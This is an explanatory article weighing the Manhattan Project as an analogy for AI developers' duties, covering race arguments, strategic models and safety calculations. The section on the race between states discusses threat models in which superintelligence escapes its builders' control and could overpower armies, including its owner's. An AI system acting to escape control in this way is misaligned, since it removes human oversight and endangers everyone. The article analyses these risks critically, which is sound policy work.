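# The Manhattan Project as an analogy for AI developers' obligations under government pressure

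## What was the Manhattan Project, and why is AI compared with it?

The Manhattan Project was the US-led wartime programme, with British and Canadian participation, that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, and some later tried to limit its use. People who build, buy, criticise or govern artificial intelligence (AI) now appeal to those scientists when they argue about what AI developers owe the public and the state. They mostly argue about frontier AI developers, the companies and their staff who build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments want those models and can press for them with contracts, appeals to patriotism, secrecy rules, blacklisting or compulsion.

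### From fission to Nagasaki

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released energy, a process they named fission. If each split also freed neutrons that split other nuclei, the reaction would sustain itself. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, had thought of such a chain reaction in 1933 and saw at once that it might make a bomb.

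Szilard took his worry to Albert Einstein, and in August 1939 Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that Szilard had prepared. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023) opens with a passage from the letter about how a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium would generate "vast amounts of power". Einstein went on to warn of extremely powerful bombs and of German interest in uranium. He asked mainly for regular contact between the government and the physicists, and for money to speed up their experiments. Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, describes the letter as encouragement to start a weapons programme before Germany finished its own. The letter did lead to a weapons programme, but Einstein asked for less than that.

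The money came slowly until Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran Roosevelt's wartime research organisation, took up the cause. According to Makhijani's *History and ethics of working on nuclear weapons*, Bush had aims beyond the war: he expected the world to belong to those who knew best how to apply science, and wanted the United States in that position.

The US Army took control of the project in 1942. General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, commanded the whole project from that September, and nobody who worked on it doubted that he was in charge, according to Atomic Photographers Guild's *Robert Julius Oppenheimer*. Groves chose J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from Berkeley, to direct Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed and assembled the bombs. Factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated out the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs. Reactors at Hanford,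 Washington, made plutonium, an artificial element that serves the same purpose.

The fourth main site was the Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, at the University of Chicago, led by the Nobel-winning physicist Arthur Compton. Scientists there achieved the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction on 2 December 1942. Portside dates the race to the bomb from this event. The Met Lab finished most of its work on the project early, and organised dissent was strongest there. James Franck, a German émigré physicist, chaired the Met Lab committee that in June 1945 advised against a surprise atomic attack on Japan.

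Two more people matter to the arguments about AI. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, advised at Los Alamos, and tried to persuade Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat came to Los Alamos with the British mission, left in late 1944, and spent much of his life working against nuclear weapons. In Scientific American's *The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists' Moral and Ethical Responsibilities*, a physicist regrets that few people have heard of Rotblat, although everyone knows Oppenheimer.

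The project cost more than $2 billion, according to Alta, a Californian magazine, and most of that went into factories rather than laboratories. It employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak in mid-1944. The spending was enormous for one weapon, but even in the most expensive year it came to about 0.4 percent of US output, which the wartime economy could bear without much strain.

The project continued after the fear of a German bomb had faded. By the end of 1944, Makhijani notes, it was clear that Germany had no viable project, yet the Americans sped up their work, with Japan as the target. The committee that set military policy for the bomb, headed by Bush, had already turned away from Germany as a target in May 1943, and the scientists building the weapon had no part in that decision. Germany surrendered in May 1945. On 16 July, the project detonated a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico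 desert in a test Oppenheimer had named Trinity. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan announced its surrender six days later. Estimates of deaths from the two bombings by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to about 210,000.

### How the comparison reached AI

Commentators have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and even contact with extraterrestrials. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) judges that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over these and some fifty others in government rhetoric, policy debate and the press.

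Among AI researchers, the comparison owes much to Richard Rhodes's Pulitzer Prize-winning history, *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). *Notes on Dark Sun*, a post on the forum LessWrong, links the book's recent popularity to *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay series in which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a new Manhattan Project for AI. Ord (2022) had already proposed the bomb as a case study for AI and other transformative technologies, because so little is known about how these new technologies will develop. Teams in several countries knew in advance that building a bomb might have tremendous consequences, and there is a record of what they then did. Rhodes has also discussed the parallels with AI in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*.

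The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in the summer of 2026 that the book had become essential reading at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The employees' book club ordered 100 copies, and Rhodes travelled to San Francisco in late 2025 to speak to its members. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts the book among his favourites and has said that he identifies with Szilard. Szilard is an awkward, though perhaps honest, model for the head of an AI company, because he did as much as anyone to get the bomb started and later fought hard to restrain it.

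Rhodes, who is 89, doubts that AI is the unique moment that many at Anthropic take it to be. He was struck by "the moral panic side", which he has seen with every new technology. He told The Information that preachers in seventeenth-century Britain called coal the devil's excrement, and that people protested against the first cars. In his view, societies slowly develop social, legal and moral controls on a new technology until they can live with it. Amodei, by contrast, puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. The atomic bomb, Rhodes's most famous subject, does not fit his pattern of gradual control very well, since no such controls existed before Hiroshima.

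Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has used the comparison for different purposes for more than a decade. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote to Elon Musk that AI almost certainly couldn't be stopped, that it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first, and that they might start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He wanted to follow the project's example in gathering several dozen of the best people. In 2019 he paraphrased Oppenheimer to the *New York Times*, saying that "Technology happens because it is possible", as Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear warfare* recounts. Oppenheimer had said that people find the deep things in science because it is possible to find them. Altman's claim about inevitability is stronger, because a technology also needs somebody to pay for it and build it. Benzinga's *Sam Altman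 Compares OpenAI To The Manhattan Project* reports that he made the comparison again in 2025 on the comedian Theo Von's podcast. He said that nobody can predict what such an invention will do to society, and offered the transistor as a milder parallel.

In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, Michael Nielsen (2023) asked AI workers what a worried person inside an AI company should do, a question Altman's remarks don't address. Nielsen had worked at Los Alamos in 1997 and 1998, though not on weapons, and he was speaking before a private screening of the film *Oppenheimer* to an audience that included many AI people. He told them about a senior person at an AI startup who had volunteered, at a party, that humanity had about a 50 percent chance of extinction from AI. When Nielsen asked why they worked on AI in that case, the person replied that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and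 car".

Nielsen called this an unusually stark version of a conversation he had had several times, and asked what moral choices are open to someone whose work may have very destructive consequences. He offered four sketches from the project, which he called caricatures:

- Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall passed the secret of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Nielsen believes that they cared deeply about doing right and made a terrible error of judgement.
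- Robert Wilson joined after thinking hard about German physics and industry. He half-heartedly considered leaving when Germany surrendered, stayed on, and regretted it.
- Oppenheimer feared the Nazis but also wanted success, and his later explanations sound to Nielsen like a search for excuses.
- Rotblat left, although he did not expect his departure to make any difference to the project.

Nielsen recommended none of these courses. He said his own thinking was "still forming" and that he was surprisingly uncomfortable with being asked to draw the connection. His reticence is sensible, because the sketches show that sincere and courageous people can make very bad choices, and a listener who already knows which figure to admire will learn little from them.

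### How an argument by analogy works

An argument by analogy infers that what was right or wrong in one case is so in another because the same reasons apply in both. Written out, it goes like this:

1. Certain people in the Manhattan Project did a certain thing.
2. They were right, or wrong, to do it, for a certain reason.
3. That reason also holds for AI developers, and nothing new in their situation outweighs it.
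4. So AI developers should, or should not, do the corresponding thing.

A similarity between AI and the atomic bomb doesn't by itself show that a choice that was right in 1944 would be right for AI developers. Two technologies can both be secret, expensive and frightening without sharing the feature that made that choice right.

In 1940, Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission, and Rudolf Peierls, both physicists in Birmingham, England, wrote a memorandum about a uranium bomb. They advised that the bomb would be practically irresistible, but that it would probably kill large numbers of civilians and Britain might therefore not want to use it. They still favoured building it, because Germany might be developing the same weapon, no shelter would give effective protection, and the best reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar weapon".

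Suppose a US company says it must build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, because a Chinese company otherwise will. Much of the 1940 reasoning applies if the danger is that a hostile state will use its AI to attack, and only an equally capable system could deter it. The reasoning doesn't apply if the danger is that superintelligence will escape the control of whoever builds it. A counter-threat can deter an enemy who wants to survive, but a second system that nobody controls would add to the danger for everyone, including its builders.

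Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, quotes the same memorandum for another purpose. He searched Rhodes's book for the reasons scientists kept building something they knew could wipe out humanity, and found them "eerily similar" to those AI developers give today. From this he concludes that people will very probably build superintelligence if it is feasible. That forecast could be correct without settling whether anyone should build it, since the same bad reasons could persuade people in both 1943 and 2026.

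The analogy also depends on which reason for building the bomb one has in mind. Posner says the project's rationale was to win the war, shorten it and save lives, a reason that lasted until Japan surrendered. Makhijani says the scientists wanted to keep Hitler from blackmailing the world with a nuclear monopoly, a reason that no longer applied by the end of 1944. An AI developer who cites the bomb's builders as a precedent has to say which reason he or she means, because only Makhijani's gives a developer a point at which to stop.

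### Build, hold back, obey

Some people invoke the Manhattan Project to urge a state to develop AI. In 2024 a congressional advisory commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. Gibbons also cites Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. That November, President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme for AI-enabled science, and asked in his order for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025). People who make this comparison appeal to the project's speed, scale and victory, and leave out its scientists' doubts. The history supports the claim that a determined state can build something very difficult in about three years, but whether the result is worth having needs a separate argument.

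Other writers want the builders to restrain themselves but disagree about what the history teaches. Posner thinks the bomb's scientists knew the risks better than anyone but felt powerless, and he hears the same alarm from AI engineers today. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) argues that scientists have considerable influence, and with it a profound moral and political responsibility. If the bomb's scientists were as powerless as Posner thinks they felt, appeals to AI developers' conscience will achieve little without a law to back them.

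This use of the comparison also makes it easy to match people's actions while overlooking their reasons. A 2024 article in Scientific American describes Ed Newton-Rex as "evocative of Rotblat" because he resigned from the AI company Stability AI. Newton-Rex objected to training models on copyrighted work without payment. Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project to stop Nazi Germany, and quit after he came to think that this was no longer its purpose. Both men left on principle, but Rotblat's reason doesn't support Newton-Rex's, which has to be judged on its own merits.

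Others want the builders to obey the government, or at least to let it decide how their technology is used. By March 2026 Anthropic was in dispute with the US Department of War, which wanted Anthropic's models for "all lawful uses", meaning anything the law allows, with no further limits from the developer. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026), written for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, responded with a thought experiment. It is mid-1945, and a private company called McBombalds owns the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer, who runs the company, telephones President Harry Truman to offer access on conditions. The company will stage a demonstration somewhere uninhabited. It will also deliver a bomb with a switch that disarms it near any population centre, but the company will keep its own arsenal and the power to turn the switch off.

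Torenberg grants that Truman's best answer is not obvious, and that the US government will not always be the most responsible steward of an invention. Still, he demands that anyone who objects to government control explain why somebody else deserves the power. The demand is fair, but he has to change the history to make it. No scientist on the Manhattan Project owned a bomb or could set terms for its delivery, and some historians would add that this made their objections easy to ignore. The real events therefore contain no precedent for a company that refuses its government or gives in to it, so Torenberg's case rests on a principle about who should command dangerous weapons in a democracy. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, would drop the comparison altogether because he thinks it consoles people and so misleads them.

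## Does fear of a rival justify building it?

The physicists who joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb were making the race argument, which holds that one should build a dangerous technology because a worse actor will otherwise get it first. American officials and AI companies now make much the same argument about China, and some companies make it about one another. The argument depends on facts about the rival, so it can stop being sound when those facts change.

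### What the physicists argued

In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) made the most careful early case for building a weapon out of fear of a rival. They urged Britain to build it as a counter-threat, even though Britain might not want to use it. They admitted that they had no information that anyone else had thought of the weapon, and that quite possibly nobody in Germany had. But all the theoretical data were already published, and a plant for separating uranium could be small enough to escape notice.

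They wanted Britain to start production as soon as possible, even if it intended the bomb only as a deterrent. Separating the uranium would take at least several months, so a country that waited for proof of a German bomb would start too late.

Frisch and Peierls also proposed ways to find out whether the threat was real. The government could look into the uranium mines under German control in Czechoslovakia, recent German purchases of uranium abroad, and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best separation method.

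They put the critical size, the smallest amount of separated uranium that would explode, far too low, at about a pound, and warned that a larger figure would make the bomb much harder to build. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium. The mistake made a German bomb look much closer than it could have been, and so made the argument for racing Germany look stronger.

James Chadwick, the British physicist who had discovered the neutron, concluded in the spring of 1941 that a bomb was "not only possible—it was inevitable", as he recalled in a 1969 interview that Tallarita quotes. He expected that others would soon have the same ideas and that some country would act on them. He began taking sleeping pills and, 28 years later, thought he had not missed a night. In 1943 he became head of the British mission to the Manhattan Project.

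Frisch and Peierls feared one particular enemy, so their argument no longer applies if that enemy drops out of the race. Chadwick expected *some* country to build the bomb. On that view there is never a point at which to stop, because another country might always build one. Even if somebody was bound to build a bomb eventually, it still mattered who built it, how soon, and how many others followed. Tallarita's remark that there is no point in asking whether one should build an inevitable bomb is therefore too strong.

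Lamperti (2012), in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, thinks there is a strong case, in hindsight, that the Allies should not have built the atomic bomb. But he can't see how anyone could have justified deciding against it in 1940 or 1941, when Germany seemed likely to have a programme well under way.

Isidor Rabi came closest to refusing. Oppenheimer offered him the post of associate director at Los Alamos, and he turned it down to keep working on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. "We could lose it with insufficient radar," he said of the war. Rabi also disliked the idea of bombing, and his family did not want to move. But his main point, which people in a race easily forget, was that even when the rival is real, the project may take good people away from work that is more useful against that rival.

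### What Germany had achieved

The German Army brought physicists together to study uranium in 1939, with Werner Heisenberg as the leading theorist. By early 1942, Army officials had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they handed most of the research to a civilian council. That June, Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who kept funding reactor work on a modest budget but did not order a bomb. Germany therefore gave up any serious attempt to build a bomb in the same year that the US Army took charge of the American project.

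In early 1945 the Germans were still trying to produce a self-sustaining chain reaction in a rock cellar at Haigerloch, in south-west Germany. The Met Lab had produced one in December 1942, but the Germans never did.

The Allies did not know this when it would have mattered most. Groves did not set up the Alsos mission until late 1943. This team of soldiers and scientists followed the Allied armies in search of German nuclear research. In November 1944 its scientific leader, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, went through papers that one of Heisenberg's colleagues had left in Strasbourg. The papers showed clearly that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one.

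According to Lamperti, the Army did not share the Alsos findings with the scientists at Los Alamos, but they came to understand the conclusion anyway. Only Rotblat left because of it. Lamperti also repeats a conversation from Goudsmit's memoir, in which Goudsmit told a major on Groves's staff that it was wonderful the Germans had no bomb: "Now we won't have to use ours." The major replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it was going to use it. Goudsmit thought he was in a race with Germany, but the major's superiors had long had other uses in mind for the bomb.

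The German scientists' own account comes from Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge where the British held ten of them from July 1945 and secretly recorded their conversations. The British government released the transcripts in 1992. When news of Hiroshima arrived, Heisenberg at first refused to believe the bomb had used uranium. That night he gave a rough explanation that implied a critical mass of tons. About a week later he gave the others a much better calculation, which suggests he had not worked through the problem during the war, though historians still argue about this.

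Heisenberg's colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that the German physicists had failed because, on principle, they had not wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn, the co-discoverer of fission, said he didn't believe it. The transcripts are better evidence of how far the programme had got than of motive, because the men had begun to explain themselves within hours of hearing about Hiroshima. Each side had badly misjudged the other, and the news shocked the Germans, who had assumed they were ahead of the Americans.

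### Szilard's attempt to withhold the knowledge

Szilard first tried to keep the rival ignorant. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was studying whether fission releases neutrons, and asked him to consider holding back the results. He also persuaded Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist then working in New York, to delay his own papers, though Fermi disliked the idea. Joliot-Curie's team published anyway, in March and April, and the New York group then saw no reason to wait. In late April scientists in two German cities told their government that nuclear explosives might be possible.

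Szilard's campaign for secrecy went better in 1940. Fermi found that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which meant a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. Szilard pressed him not to publish this, and Fermi gave way, with some anger. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe tested impure graphite and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The German programme turned to heavy water, which it got mostly from a single plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly attacked. It is uncertain how much difference Fermi's silence made, because German officials also considered very pure graphite too expensive.

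Information still leaked. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the discovery of element 93, an obvious step towards plutonium, and British physicists protested. American scientists then set up a voluntary system for screening sensitive papers before journals printed them. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the leading fission researchers no longer appeared in American journals, and wrote to Stalin that this meant a secret bomb project.

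Szilard's campaign for secrecy probably helped by withholding one measurement that was difficult to repeat. It came too late to protect the basic idea, which, as Frisch and Peierls had pointed out, any competent physicist could get from published work. Withholding a particular result can delay a rival who lacks it, but it won't stop one who knows the technology is possible and has the people to work it out.

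### The AI race between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, explains why a state might fear a rival building superintelligence first. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to find every hidden nuclear submarine and mobile launcher, or build a missile shield that left its enemies unable to strike back. It would then have a "strategic monopoly" on power, leaving its rivals at its mercy.

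The best case for racing is that if a monopoly is possible and somebody will get it, a democracy would surely rather have it than live under an authoritarian state that does. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons".

Yet Hendrycks and colleagues think an attempt at monopoly would fail because rivals would sabotage the project, by secretly degrading its training runs or, at worst, by bombing its data centres. They call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and believe it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The Manhattan Project didn't have this problem, because Germany did not know about Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and could not have bombed it anyway.

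Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the racers' two premises, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage and that states understand this and want to survive. They then argue that the same premises make racing extremely dangerous:

- A rival who expects to lose everything has a reason to attack first. The project would be too big to hide, and if spies can get into it, the rival may simply steal the result.
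- A system that can defeat any army can also defeat its owner's army if it gets out of control. It would probably reach that level by improving very fast, which leaves little time to develop methods of control.
- The few people who command such a system would have a decisive advantage over their own country too, so an American victory might finish off the democracy it was meant to protect.

Their argument then turns on what kind of game the states are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both suffer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this picture to advocates of racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across the board, and rejects it. Katzke and Futerman say that the states are really in a trust dilemma, where each prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects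 the other to. Their illustrative payoffs are as follows:

| | Payoff to each state |
|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 each |
| Both race | 1 each |
| Only one races | 2 to the racer, 0 to the other |

With these numbers, a state that puts the chance of its rival racing at *q* can expect 10(1 − *q*) from holding back and 2(1 − *q*) + *q* from racing. Holding back is better unless *q* is above 8/9, or about 89 percent. But if winning alone were worth 12 instead of 2, racing would be better at every value of *q*. The choice therefore depends mainly on whether a state would rather win alone than have nobody build the technology. Katzke and Futerman's three dangers are reasons to think a state would prefer that nobody build it, if its leaders believe in those dangers.

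Leaders may stop believing in them at a bad moment. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, warned that states would find it easy to cooperate while the path to AGI was unclear, and much harder once they could see an engineering problem that money would solve. They expected a prisoner's dilemma to take hold at that stage, which nuclear weapons had reached by 1942. Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement with verification, arguing that a superintelligence project would be large and easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Both claims would have to stay true for years for verification to keep working.

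### The AI race between companies

A company cannot justify building AI by saying that it must defend itself against conquest by another company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) offers a different justification. Not building AI, he writes, would deny people its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states, but rushing it would be reckless. Anthropic's middle way is to show that a careful company can succeed, so that others have to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that the danger depends on the choices of the people who build AI.

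This is the best version of the company argument. It goes beyond the claim that somebody else would do the work anyway, but it holds only if the careful company really makes the others more careful. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, believes that both are "gambling with our lives". Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, also quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Hubinger thinks the company is trying its best, but he says it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

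Competitive pressure helps explain why people who believe this keep going. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies cited "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the means of pacing automated AI development. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this pressure formally. Ordinarily, a firm waits longer before an irreversible step when a mistake would do more harm. In the paper's model, however, the same catastrophe threatens every player's payoff, so it doesn't affect any player's choice about whether to wait, and they race. This doesn't excuse racing, because a developer whose haste makes the catastrophe more likely can't leave that risk out of its decision.

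*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this haste. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so adding safety slows a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as disaster.

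Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and if *µ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

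The surprise comes when the teams know more. With enmity at 1 and *µ* at 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut corners. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, the enmity between the teams, so a smaller lead means less safety. Public knowledge is dangerous because many races are close. If the leader learns that the second team is far behind, it can be completely safe. Alsos found that Germany was in roughly that position.

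The model also weakens the case for a careful company entering the race, because extra teams generally increase the danger. With private information, they can reduce it, but only when capability matters much more than risk-taking. Amodei could fairly reply that the model doesn't allow one team to raise another's standards. It also doesn't allow teams to bargain, though Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging projects. Secrecy would make both harder. According to *ai race*, an entry on a forum for effective altruists, even talking about AI as a winner-take-all contest may make cooperation harder.

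### A worked example

The race argument is easier to test with numbers, even invented ones. The expected harm that racing avoids is the harm the rival would do by building the technology first, multiplied by how much racing reduces the chance that the rival does so. If racing adds more harm than it avoids, the argument fails.

All the figures below are made up, on a scale where sole possession by the rival counts as 100.

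| Case | Rival first if you hold back | Rival first if you race | Harm avoided | Harm added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bomb, on beliefs in 1942 | 40% | 10% | 30 | 5 |
| The bomb, on knowledge in early 1945 | 1% | 0% | 1 | 5 |
| AI, where losing control is as bad as the rival winning | 60% | 30% | 30 | 15 |
| AI, where losing control is three times as bad | 60% | 30% | 30 | 45 |
| AI, where the rival speeds up in reply | 60% | 50% | 10 | 15 |

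In the 1942 case, the added harm of 5 stands for things like taking physicists away from radar work and the chance of using the bomb needlessly. Racing was easily the better choice, and would have been even if the believed chance of a German bomb had been much lower. That is why Lamperti's verdict on 1940 and 1941 seems right even though the fear turned out to be mistaken. By early 1945 the harm avoided by racing had almost gone, so racing against Germany no longer made sense. Anyone who wanted to continue because of Japan or the Soviet Union needed a new argument with its own numbers.

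The AI rows are based on the assumptions that racing raises the chance of losing control from 10 percent to 25 percent, and that an out-of-control system would harm everyone, including the winner. The starting figure has some support. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The rise to 25 percent is purely an assumption, and someone who thinks racing adds only two or three percentage points will get a different answer.

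If losing control is no worse than defeat, racing is still the better choice, by 30 to 15. Katzke and Futerman give an example of a state reasoning this way. The United States estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and, if it doesn't, a 20 percent chance that China will. It counts the two outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead. But for humanity, extinction is surely worse than Chinese dominance, and if it is more than twice as bad, racing is the worse choice in this example.

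In the last row, the harms are equal, as in the third, but the rival responds. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and if they do, much of the expected lead disappears. Germany's decision in 1942 was not a response to the American project, which it knew little about, whereas China can read American companies' announcements the day they appear.

### Anthropic's training delay

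In November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. The company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. No incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", since US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

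Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a much smaller figure for the resulting delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The median estimate from the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The figures differ because Anthropic delayed one training run while its research continued.

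Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on improving later models' capabilities during the first 14 days after training. Lifland estimates that this would matter more if the company kept it up while AI was taking over AI research, because it would then delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

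Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. Lifland views the direction more favorably but wants a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead, and so thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary.

The small estimate weakens both Anthropic's claim to have made a large sacrifice and its excuse for not doing more. If six weeks without pretraining delays progress by a few days, a company with a lead of 6 to 12 months over China could wait much longer before China gave it a reason to hurry. Its American competitors, at most a few months away, are a more immediate source of pressure, but they don't pose a threat comparable to Nazi Germany.

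## What is owed when the work might destroy everything?

Anyone who decides to race needs some estimate of the harm the technology itself could do. The Manhattan Project physicists had to make one in 1942, when Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. They concluded that it wouldn't, and they were right. Some AI researchers now want companies to do the same sort of calculation, but AI developers don't have a theory for calculating an upper limit on the harm, as the physicists did.

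### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to discuss the physics of the bomb. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) names eight of them, including Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski. Teller was already thinking about a more powerful weapon, which later became the hydrogen bomb. It would use the heat of a fission bomb to make light nuclei fuse, releasing more energy. Air is mostly nitrogen, whose nuclei can also fuse. Teller wondered whether a bomb could heat the air enough to start this fusion, and whether each reaction would then heat the surrounding air until the whole atmosphere had burned.

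*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) contains the account Bethe gave Horgan in 1991. Oppenheimer called the idea that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere "a terrible possibility" and went to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday in Michigan. Meanwhile, Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, given that their positive charges repel each other. He found it "just incredibly unlikely". Bethe recalled that Teller accepted this very quickly, and that Oppenheimer did too when he returned.

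Compton, however, wrote in his memoir that he and Oppenheimer had thought further experiments were necessary to rule ignition out, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Nobody had measured the relevant reactions by the time of the Trinity test three years later, so the physicists had to rely on theory.

### Energy gained and energy lost

The best-known version of the argument is LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Teller and a technician, Cloyd Marvin. It dates from 1946, the year after Trinity, so nobody could have relied on it to approve the test, though Konopinski had worked on the problem during the war. The reasoning goes like this:

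1. Two nitrogen nuclei collide fast enough to overcome their repulsion, and fuse. In the most worrying reaction they form magnesium and a helium nucleus, and release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy.
2. The fast-moving products hit other nuclei and heat them, which makes further fusion more likely.
3. The hot nuclei also heat the electrons around them. Electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei, and because air is transparent to X-rays, that energy escapes.
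4. The burning can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

Since nobody knew how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, the three men overestimated the rate on purpose. In one version, they assumed that every collision produced a reaction, and in another they allowed for the repulsion between slower nuclei. Energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature in both versions.

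Their "safety factor" was the ratio of the energy the air would lose to the energy it would gain. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes their finding that it falls to about 1.6 just above a temperature of 10 MeV. That is a thin margin when one of the inputs is a guess, and they called the fall "disquieting".

But no bomb could bring the air anywhere near 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the air or water around an atomic bomb at roughly 1 million degrees. The heated region would also have to be more than 50 metres in radius, or the particles would escape before passing on their energy. To heat that much air to 10 MeV, a bomb would have to split every nucleus in more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, over 15,000 times what the Hiroshima bomb held. In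 a fireball that large, X-rays would also collide with the hot electrons and take away still more of their energy.

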